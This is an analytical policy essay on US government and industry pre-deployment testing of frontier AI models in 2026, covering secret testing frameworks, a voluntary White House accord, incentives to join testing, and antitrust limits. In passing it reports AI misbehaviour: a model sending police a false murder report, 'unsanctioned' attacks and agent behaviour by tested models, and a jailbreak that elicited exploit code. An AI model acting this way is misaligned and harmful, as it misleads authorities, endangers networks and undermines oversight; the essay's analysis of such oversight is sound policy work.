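CBS News reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say that it took place. Outsiders therefore can't distinguish a developer whose model did badly from one that never took part. Developers can choose to disclose a review, as OpenAI did when Sam Altman said that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the process "productive". Such disclosures put only weak pressure on other developers, even though silence might suggest that they have something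 to hide, because nobody outside knows what a good result would be. A developer can truthfully say that it submitted a model and leave customers to assume that the model passed.

It is unclear how the framework treats open-weight models. The order doesn't mention them, and its threshold depends on what a model can do, so their developers could presumably ask for a review like anyone else. While the framework's text is secret, outside readers can't check whether it exempts open-weight models or holds them to a stricter rule. The order's timetable suits these models badly because it assumes that trusted partners get a model first, while a developer of open models may release the weights to everyone at once.

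Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, British testers could lose their early access to American models. Britain's AI Security Institute published results on Astra on 28 September, so any such restriction did not completely block its access to that model. A restriction could still limit when the institute gets a model or which version.

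### Is a request from the White House voluntary?

Some observers think the administration already runs what Conner calls a "de facto" licensing system for models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would require developers to get approval before release, and adds that the bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The paper makes this point in a parenthesis and doesn't argue for it, so it needs checking against what officials have done.

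The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic is the clearest case of compulsion. At least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to the commerce secretary and the national cyber director about it, according to The National's *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026). But the order came after a public release and concerned a jailbreak, so it doesn't show that Anthropic had needed permission for the release.

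OpenAI's case is closer to licensing, because the company limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request, knowing what had happened to Anthropic. In a statement quoted by The National, OpenAI called the limit a short-term step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* described the reviews under the June order as "nominally voluntary".

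On 17 July, CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models. The story, which ChinaTechNews reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relies on two people familiar with the matter. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. The official told CNBC that testing was voluntary and that companies still decided when and how widely to release a model, according to Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele*.

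That same week the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities with private companies. The June order had called for such a clearinghouse to prevent duplicate searches for the same flaw and to prioritise patches. One of CNBC's sources expected that the White House would also use the programme to decide which organisations can test or use the latest models.

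The two accounts can be reconciled because CNBC's sources were talking about who gets a model early, while the official was talking about whether it is released at all. A government that picks the first customers hasn't vetoed the release, but it has taken over a decision developers used to make. If CNBC's anonymous sources are right, "de facto licensing" seems a fair description of early access in the summer of 2026. The broader claim, that no frontier model can be released without permission, rests on very few cases.

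An actual licence would also give developers things they lack now, because a licensing law normally sets out criteria, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. A company that gets a phone call from the White House has none of these. Companies hoping to become trusted partners are not much better off. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, pointed out in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the status has no established criteria, so nobody can properly assess who is eligible. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested that membership of the whitelist might be among the most sought-after in corporate America.

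### An accord with dates but no penalties

The administration's next step relied much less on government testing. On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, was not among the six. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promise to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee it all.

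Officials do no testing under the accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the auditor's task as assessing whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, which an auditor could do without testing how well the company's newest model attacks a network. The accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves.

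The accord has no legal force. It carries no penalties, and companies don't have to publish their audit results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reported. For a few days it looked as if this might change. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* wrote on 30 September that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. By 5 October Trump had ruled out federal regulation of AI, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*

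The White House's AI task force is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump announced it on 4 October, and it adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). El Cronista found nothing that gave it a role in enforcing the accord. Its main known product will be a report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Crowell & Moring say it has 120 days to produce the report, which would make it due by about 1 February 2027.

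On 3 December the task force met the six companies, and they agreed on dates. The White House statement, which Reuters quotes in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, covers all four parts of the accord.

| Part of the accord | What the companies agreed in December | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 | Which "critical areas" the controls must monitor |
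| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Whether it can hold up a release |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | When the first audit is due, and by what method |
| Board committee | "Aim to" have it meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | Whether anyone outside the company will see the review |

The open question about critical areas comes from IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of Semafor's reporting. The gap is large because a company that can choose what to monitor will meet a minimum standard much more easily.

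Hashim and colleagues write that the task force "set" the deadline for hiring auditors, which makes it sound like an order. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), reported that officials and company leaders agreed on the deadlines together and that the accord is nonbinding. The White House's wording supports this account. On 4 December AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still described the accord as voluntary.

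A company could also meet all these dates without an outsider examining any model. Nvidia, for example, could hire an auditor on 31 December, hold its board meeting in January and then publish the weights of Nemotron 4 Super before the auditor reported.

Officials have sometimes talked as if they had more power than this. Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, said on 12 October that developers must test their products before release and tell the government about problems. "We're not just going to sit around and wait," he added, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He thought auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the power to check compliance and pursue enforcement. He also pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility. These laws mostly apply after something has gone wrong. They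 may encourage developers to test their models, but they don't give officials the right to see a model before release.

The Turkish broadcaster TRT reported a firmer instruction in *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. TRT said the task force told the industry on 10 October to report cases of out-of-control agents to federal authorities immediately or face the consequences. A few days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models had sent Philadelphia's police a false report of a murder more than two months before the disclosure. TRT calls the instruction mandatory but cites no law that would make it so, and a single foreign report is weak evidence for such a large claim. Even if the report is accurate, the instruction concerns accidents, so a developer could comply fully without submitting a model for testing.

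In early December 2026, no general federal rule required a developer to submit a model for testing before release. A developer could decline, but doing so risked displeasing the administration.

### How much of this needs to be secret?

There is a good case for keeping the NSA's test questions secret. Hassabis wants secret tests too, so that developers can't train their models for them. Questions based on unpatched flaws in real software would help criminals if published. Foreign governments could also infer from the questions which attacks the NSA worries about and perhaps which ones it can carry out itself. Secrecy about the models also benefits developers, who are more willing to hand over an unreleased model if its details won't reach a competitor.

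These reasons apply much less to the scheme's rules. A foreign spy would learn little from knowing whether the framework covers open-weight models, or how a hospital can apply to become a trusted partner. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group that has asked the White House to release the framework, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech organisation, made a related complaint in June about the limits on access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. "What factors are they using?" he asked in The National. He regards building and using AI as speech that the US constitution protects. People who disagree with him about that can still think a company should be able to find out why the government turned it away.

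The Federation of American Scientists worries instead that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark has a mistake, nobody outside the agency could notice. For example, the NSA might give models too small a token budget and conclude that a dangerous one falls below the threshold. The developer would have no reason to complain, and nobody else would know.

The federation's remedy would keep the test secret. It wants the Defense Department to use federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation concedes that the extra step would take time and resources. But the centres depend on government money, some of it from agencies whose work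 they would be checking. They would probably be good at catching technical errors, but less willing to say that the NSA had set the threshold in the wrong place.

The federation wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. The White House could go further and publish which developers took part and how many days of access each gave. A company might reasonably object while its model was still secret, but that objection would no longer apply once the model was released.

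## What does a developer gain or lose by joining?

A developer that joins a testing scheme bears most of the burden, while its competitors share much of the benefit. Each company therefore has a reason to let the others go first, even if all of them would be better off if everyone joined. How serious this problem is depends on what a developer can gain only by joining.

### What a developer can expect to gain

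The most valuable gain is probably the expertise of the National Security Agency, which has a classified benchmark and knows attacks that no private security firm does. Early access also gives officials time to act on what they find. Under the draft executive order that Trump declined to sign in May, agencies would have used that time to put defences in place before attackers could exploit the new model, according to Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*. This would also help the developer, which doesn't want its model used to hack hospitals in the first week after release.

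Sharing the fixed costs of testing is a smaller gain. Suppose a good set of test networks costs $5 million to build. Five developers sharing it equally would each pay $1 million, plus the cost of computing power for their own tests. The Indian Express reported in July that the Open Secure AI Alliance plans shared infrastructure of roughly this kind for testing AI systems. The largest developers have already built their own test networks, so a newcomer would save much more than they would.

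A developer may also gain credibility by joining. Hassabis expects tested developers to gain prestige, and OpenAI chose to disclose the government's review of GPT-6 Astra. Since June, when the government forced Anthropic's models off the market, a good reputation in Washington has had obvious commercial value. Insurers might also charge tested developers less because they would know more about the risk they were covering, but no one seems to have reported such a saving so far.

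Joining early can also give a company influence over the rules, and the White House accord is the best example. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) quotes a source who said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began thinking about the accord at a state dinner the week before the signing. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that he then drafted it. The accord has no common auditor or test, which suits Meta because the company had opposed a common testing body.

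Finally, a working voluntary scheme may reduce the pressure for a law. Constantin observed on 4 September, in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (2026), that every binding review proposed in Washington had become voluntary. Developers disagree about whether less pressure for a law is a gain. In June, Amodei asked for mandatory testing for cyber and other severe risks, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His request could be sincere and also serve his company's interests, because a developer that already pays for thorough testing benefits when the law makes its competitors pay too.

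### What it can lose

OpenAI and Anthropic want to test each other's models, but the terms they have discussed show how much they worry about leaks. In September, they were negotiating a legally binding agreement for the tests, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary of the month. Each would let the other send requests to its models through the kind of connection customers use, and both would promise not to keep the other's data. The agreement would cover only models already on sale. If they need a contract and a ban on keeping data even for those models, a developer will want much more protection before it gives a competitor an unreleased model with the safeguards off.

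Testing can also create evidence for a lawsuit against the developer. If a tester warns in writing that a model can break into hospital networks, and a criminal then uses it to do that, the hospital's lawyers will want to use the warning as evidence. But declining the test carries legal risk too. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), argued in September that existing law covers "dangerous, unvetted or defective products", and "unvetted" describes a model whose developer declined a test. Fear of liability is therefore a fairly weak reason not to join, at least for a developer that intends to act on the results, though it is a much stronger reason for one that expects to release the model whatever the tester finds.

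Bad results can also become public, as they did when the UK AI Security Institute reported on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks. Customers had no comparable report on models the institute hadn't tested, and those models may well have been worse.

A model has the same faults whether or not its developer joins a scheme. If a tester had found the jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 a month before release, Anthropic might have been able to fix it privately and keep its models on the market.

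### How much does a month cost?

Delay is the drawback of joining that companies have fought over most openly. The May draft of Trump's AI order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before public release. Technology companies pushed for 14 days, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reported that OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, broadly supported the order. The version Trump signed in June allows up to 30 days.

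A 30-day wait would use up about 61% of the typical lead a developer has held since early 2024. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. GPT-4 had led for roughly a year from its release in March 2023, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes, so the same wait would have used up only about 8% of its lead.

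The 61% figure applies only if the finished model is otherwise ready for release when the government starts testing it. In practice, the developer still has to write a safety report, tune its filters, find enough servers and brief its first customers. If this work takes three weeks and starts on the same day as the test, a 30-day test delays the release by only nine days.

| Length of the test | Share of a seven-week lead if the model sits idle | Share if the developer needs three weeks to prepare anyway |
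|---|---|---|
| 14 days (what companies wanted in May) | 29% | 0% |
| 30 days (the maximum in the June order) | 61% | 18% |
| 90 days (the maximum in the May draft) | 184% | 141% |

A 30-day test of Claude Mythos Preview could have caused no delay, because it would have fitted into the six weeks of internal use before the announcement. But testers who start early may examine a different version from the one customers get, so somebody would have to repeat the most important tests at the end.

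The delay also doesn't accumulate from one model to the next. If a developer waits 30 days with each of five models, the fifth comes out 30 days late, not 150, as long as work on the next model continues during the test. A developer loses its lead mostly when it waits and its competitors don't. If they all wait the same 30 days, customers get each model a month later, but no developer loses its lead because all the release dates move together.

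The seven-week median is only a rough guide. Most new models never lead the index, and customers don't all switch suppliers on the day the lead changes. The index also measures general ability, while a company that buys a model for security work cares mainly about its ability at that work. On 4 November, Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index, according to its *Our latest work*, so a new calculation might give a somewhat different median. Still, the figure explains why companies that could accept 14 days objected to 90. With a 90-day wait and no overlap, the typical leading model would have lost its lead before it came out.

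A bad result can delay release much longer than the test itself. If there is a 10% chance that testers find a fault that takes 60 days to fix, the expected delay grows by six days. A developer shouldn't count all six as a loss from joining, because the fault would exist without the test and the developer might have had to fix it after release.

### Five developers and a sixth

Companies might stay out of a scheme that would benefit all of them, as a simple example shows. Five developers each decide whether to submit their models for testing. A developer that joins loses 4 (in arbitrary units) through delay, staff time and the risk of leaks. Each developer that joins also brings a benefit of 1 to every developer, including itself, because there are fewer disastrous releases to frighten customers and provoke a crackdown.

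If all five developers join, each receives 5 and pays 4, for a net gain of 1. If none join, each gets 0. But a developer that stays out while the other four join receives 4 and pays nothing.

| How many of the other four join | Result for a developer that joins | Result for a developer that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |

In every row, a developer does better by 3 if it stays out, because it saves the cost of 4 and loses only the benefit of 1 from its own participation. Five sensible developers could all reason this way and end up with 0 each, although they would have had 1 each if they had all joined.

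If members receive a private benefit worth more than 3 that outsiders can't have, a developer does better by joining whatever the others do. Access to the NSA's tests, or a contract with a bank that buys only tested models, might be worth that much to some developers. If running the test alongside other preparation cuts its cost from 4 to 2, a private benefit of just over 1 is enough.

A penalty of more than 3 for staying out would have the same effect, which is close to what critics of the May draft feared. According to Mint, David Sacks and the executives who contacted Trump warned that companies would feel compelled to seek clearance, whatever the order said, because they would fear the consequences of not having it. Sacks added that a future administration could abuse the system. Officials replied that a future administration wouldn't be bound by the order anyway. That is true but not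 very reassuring, because a future administration could keep the testing process and drop the limits on it.

An agreement that takes effect only if all five developers sign would also remove the gain from staying out. A developer that refuses then gets 0 instead of 4, because its refusal cancels the agreement for everyone. If the other four have signed, it gets 1 by signing, so it should sign. If one of the others refuses, it loses nothing by signing. A company could still sign and then quietly skip the test, so somebody has to check.

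If there is a sixth developer that hasn't signed, it receives 5 from the five members and contributes nothing, while each member still ends up with 1. Rewriting the agreement to require all six would persuade the sixth to sign if it believed the others would otherwise abandon testing, since it would get 2 by signing and 0 if testing stopped. But the sixth can see that the other five would rather go ahead without it and get 1 each than stop and get 0, so it can ignore their threat and collect its 5. The threat was more believable with only five developers, because four members without the fifth would get 0 each and have no reason to continue.

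All of this assumes that the sixth developer does no harm. The five members can tolerate a free rider that doesn't undermine their efforts. But if it publishes an open-weight model with the same hacking ability that the members are restricting, their caution achieves less. If the value of each member's participation falls from 1 to 0.75, each member receives 3.75, gives up 4 and would be better off leaving. The break-even value is 0.8, so a loss of more than a fifth is enough to break the agreement. The outsider could also break it by taking customers from the members while they wait.

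The example leaves out other things that could change the answer. All developers in it are equal, but in practice a company with a long lead can more easily tolerate a delay, and a small one may be unable to bear a loss of 4. Joining is also a single decision in the example, whereas real developers release models several times a year and can stop cooperating with a company that cheats, which makes cooperation easier. The benefit of 1 exists only if the test is good enough to catch dangerous models, and if it isn't, staying out is the right choice.

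### Those who stayed out

TRT Haber's *Musk ve Zuckerberg yapay zeka düzenleme planlarını geciktirmek için Trump ile görüştü* reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued in private conversations at the White House that the standards body Hassabis had proposed would concentrate power in certain companies and hinder competition. Such accounts call for some caution, because after the May order collapsed, Musk denied reports that he had talked Trump out of it, and Meta said that Zuckerberg had spoken to the president only afterwards.

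Their public arguments differ. According to Fladgate, Zuckerberg thinks developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. In the example's terms, he is claiming that the private benefit of careful testing is already above 3. If he is right, developers will test thoroughly without a scheme. That may be true of a disaster that the public could trace to one company's model, but it is less convincing when the damage falls on strangers who never find out which model the attacker used.

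Huang considers existing law sufficient, but he also said that a laboratory that can't contain its experiments should shut down rather than ship unsafe products. Nvidia is unusual because it sells chips to nearly every developer. The example assumes that each company benefits when others join, but if joining slowed those developers down, Nvidia could sell fewer chips even if it never joined itself. This doesn't refute Huang's argument, but it suggests that better testing terms wouldn't win him over.

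Musk proposed that the leading companies, rather than an independent public body, test one another's models before release. This would give his company, xAI, access to its competitors' unreleased models, a considerable private benefit. A small developer without the staff to test other companies' models would gain much less.

Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House event in September but did not sign the accord, according to Stan. Both companies publish their own cyber thresholds, so indifference to the risk is probably not the reason. The accord has no penalties, so a company may lose little by waiting to see how it develops.

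Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not join the Open Secure AI Alliance at its launch and gave no public reason, but the incentives to stay out are fairly clear. Nvidia presented the alliance as an answer to relying exclusively on closed models, which are what OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell. By joining, those two companies would have publicly supported an argument against their own products, in return for tools that the alliance intends to publish anyway.

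Developers that usually cooperate can also turn down a particular tester. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving the UK AI Security Institute access, although it had given access to similar American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, notes that the institute had recently posted about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 25 September that Anthropic had declined to give access for the second time in a month and that OpenAI might withhold new models too.

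Some British officials suspected that the US administration had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, an Azerbaijani summary of the same newspaper's reporting. Nobody has confirmed this, but it fits the facts at least as well as the idea that Anthropic was avoiding another bad report, particularly as it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A US request would explain why the first users were all American, which a fear of British testers would not. After June, a developer might reasonably value Washington's goodwill more than anything a British test could offer.

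Open-weight developers have better reasons than most to stay out. If a test goes badly, they can't rely on filters or restricted access, so their main options are to retrain the model or withhold it. They therefore risk more by being tested and have less to gain from a staged release. 李 reports that some people in the industry also fear SAFA could keep open-model developers from helping to write the standards.

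Chinese developers have even less reason to join an American scheme, because they would be giving unreleased models to a government that treats them as strategic competitors. If they don't join, an American agency can still download and test their open-weight models, but only after release.

These developers most closely resemble the sixth company in the example. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. If the developers of closed models wait 30 days and the open-weight developers don't, the gap between releases shrinks by about a quarter. That loss is real but bearable, and it seems too small to support the claim that any delay gives China the lead. A 90-day wait would close three quarters of the gap, which would make the objection much stronger.

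### Would an agreement be legal?

Developers that agree to test their models together are competitors, so competition law limits what they can agree on. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually judge a collaboration under the "rule of reason", weighing its harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

On 12 September Amodei called on the US government to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". It isn't clear how narrow a waiver he meant. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the request as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development, which goes well beyond comparing test results. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress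 and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The regulations would keep new competitors out, and the exemption would let the existing ones stop competing. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. A month earlier, he had called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and pointed to their nearly weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Since he sees frequent releases as a sign of a healthy market, he is likely to be wary when companies offer to slow them down.

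OpenAI's Lehane said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and didn't need a waiver just to talk about safety. He and Amodei may both be right, because they seem to have had different conversations in mind.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes sharing technical safety information from discussing competitive plans. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that companies could share technical information about cyber threats with little antitrust risk, as long as they did not discuss prices, output or business plans. Reports of jailbreaks, new attack methods and escapes from test environments fit this description well. Joint testing can also be lawful if it is reasonably necessary for safety. Discussions of release dates, unreleased capabilities and the pace of development are much riskier because developers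 compete on them.

Agreements on pre-deployment testing can fall on either side of this line. Suppose five developers agree to use the same cyber range and the same number of attempts. This restricts nobody's product, and a court would probably accept it. If they also agree to wait 30 days before release, they have agreed on timing. If they agree to hold back any model that completes the range, they have limited what they sell. Each added commitment makes the scheme more useful for safety but harder to defend in court.

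The developers could reduce the risk by each sending their models separately to an independent tester that doesn't pass on release dates or results, and by making their own release decisions. But they would then lose the main advantage of a joint agreement, which is knowing that the others are waiting too. A waiting period set by law carries much less risk for companies that obey it, because they haven't agreed on anything with one another.

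An agreement among competitors can violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would be unsafe. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case to warn against letting agencies trade competition for safety. Most of the experts in the collection opposed a formal antitrust exemption, and several wanted guidance from the agencies.

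Even supportive officials can't entirely remove the antitrust risk, because customers and states can bring their own cases. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, a group of AI subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They allege an unlawful agreement to slow AI development and cite the executives' public support for Amodei's proposal, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Public praise for a competitor's essay falls short of an agreement, and the case may well fail. But the companies still have to pay lawyers to defend against it, and their executives have a new reason to be careful about what they endorse.

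The worry that safety standards will shut out competitors is also a legal one. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* argues that a company that helps set a threshold has some influence over whether and when a competitor's model can clear it. The post also cites an argument that Anthropic's Project Glasswing might break Section 1 of the Sherman Act, because its members share security information and get a powerful model that others can't have. This seems a harsh reading of a programme for fixing critical software, but an excluded company would have a plausible complaint if the members of a testing scheme got early access to valuable models and also decided who could join. Open membership and published criteria would answer most of that complaint.

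The developers could describe a specific scheme to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it expects to challenge the scheme. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, has said that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". A letter wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, though courts may find it persuasive. To request one, the companies would have to write down exactly what they want to agree on, including whether they mean to coordinate their tests or their release dates.

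## Have voluntary testing commitments changed what is released, and when?

Developers delayed, restricted or reworked several frontier models in 2026, but mostly for reasons other than outside testing. In most cases the developer cited its own tests or general safety concerns, and in one the US government forced a model off the market. There is no public record of a developer cancelling or postponing a release because an outside pre-deployment test went badly. Developers may well have fixed faults that outside testers found without saying so, since they have no need to announce a fault they repair before launch.

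### What would count as a change

A testing commitment changes a release if it leads the developer to delay, restrict, alter or cancel something that would otherwise have gone ahead as planned. Developers rarely publish launch dates months in advance, so an outsider usually can't tell a postponed release from one that was not yet due. If a company announces that it needs another month for safety work, it may have found a danger, or it may be short of servers and using safety as an excuse.

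Even when a release clearly changed, the cause may not be a commitment. Two causes are evidence that testing commitments work: an outside tester found a fault, or the developer's own policy required safeguards that weren't ready, usually because of a result from its own staff. An incident, such as a model breaking into a real company, can also force a delay, as can commercial or political pressure, but neither is evidence that commitments work. In 2026 all four causes often occurred within days of one another.

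### Promises from 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies joined them over the following year. They promised to have new models tested before release, both internally and by outsiders, for risks including cyber risk. The promise covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. It set no pass mark and no consequence for failing, so a company could release a model immediately after alarming test results without breaking its commitment.

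At Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that several of them had still not given the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, the early access that the prime minister had announced. Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it that June, so at least some of the delay was due to slow arrangements rather than refusal.

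At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that bears much more directly on release. They would publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds by February 2025, and they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The deadline clearly had some effect on what companies published, since Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all released frameworks within days of it. xAI published a draft, then missed its own deadline for the final version.

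Voluntary testing commitments had less effect on launches. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 as an "experimental" model and published its first safety report about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model, and xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a report the following month. The companies may have tested these models before release, but outsiders couldn't check the testing during the weeks when a warning would have been most useful. Each company could also use a term such as "experimental" or "frontier" to argue that it had kept its promise.

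The clearest change to a release in these years came from a developer's own policy. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, because it could not rule out from its tests that the model would give significant help with biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI said in September 2025 that an outside tester, CAISI, had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. Customers were already using the product by then, so CAISI's work improved it but did not affect its launch.

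### What the compliance scores measure

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used public information to score companies against a rubric based on the 2023 commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%.

OpenAI's 83% is a score for public evidence that it met its commitments, not the share of promises it kept. The commitments are often vague, so the researchers had to decide what would satisfy each one, and they had to rely on what companies chose to publish. A company that tested carefully and published nothing would score like one that did no testing. The researchers concede that what companies have done to fulfil the commitments remains highly uncertain. They blame the design of the commitments, because the White House collected public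 promises without creating a mechanism to monitor them or inform the public.

It is also hard to attribute the ranking to signing. Forum members are mostly large companies with safety teams and staff who write reports. Even if the White House had not asked for commitments, they would probably have outscored Apple, which joined a year late and doesn't compete at the frontier.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, has experts grade companies more broadly, on their safety practices as a whole. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade of the eight companies, a C+. Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got grades in the D range. Neither exercise measures whether launches were delayed or cancelled, so a developer that tested every model and released each one on schedule could do as well as one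 that cancelled two launches.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic used to promise in its safety policy that it would pause development of a model if safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change is defensible, because a pause by one developer does little good if a competitor releases the same capability a few weeks later. But a promise that lapses when competitors are close won't bind a company when it is most tempted to cut corners.

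The new policy dropped Anthropic's firmest commitment. It took effect on the same day that Anthropic's staff got an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that might have tested that commitment. No public evidence links the two events, and companies take months to rewrite such policies.

It is hard to say how much the pledge achieved. Anthropic never publicly announced a pause under it, but six weeks after dropping it the company withheld Mythos Preview from the public, which its policy did not require, and in November it postponed training its next model. At Anthropic, at least, the written promise has been a poor guide to what the company would do.

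### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic's own tests probably led to the restriction on Mythos Preview, since its researchers had watched the model find zero-days before the announcement. The UK AI Security Institute published its results only after Anthropic had ruled out a general release, so that report can't have caused the decision. Earlier private findings might have contributed.

The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with much stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in the last month of that wait it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on those safeguards.

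The export controls that led Anthropic to suspend both models came three days later, on Friday 12 June. They lasted 18 days, and customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July. The cause was the jailbreak reported by Amazon's researchers, who had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then gave the exploit task to other models. Every one it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If that is right, the suspension withheld almost nothing that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had a reason to play the jailbreak down. But it also reports that researchers at CAISI, which is part of the department that had issued the order, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

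Anthropic changed the product by training a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. This is the best-documented change of the year, but it offers little support for voluntary testing before release, because the fault came to light afterwards and the government used compulsion. Politics also played a visible part in the aftermath. On 1 September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Axios that Anthropic had "done what we asked", according to the blog post *GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026).

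The episode did produce a new voluntary commitment. Anthropic promised to give designated government partners expanded early access to its models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It limited the promise to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and it didn't say who would decide which models qualify.

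### GPT-6 Astra from warning to report

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the fullest public record of any release in 2026.

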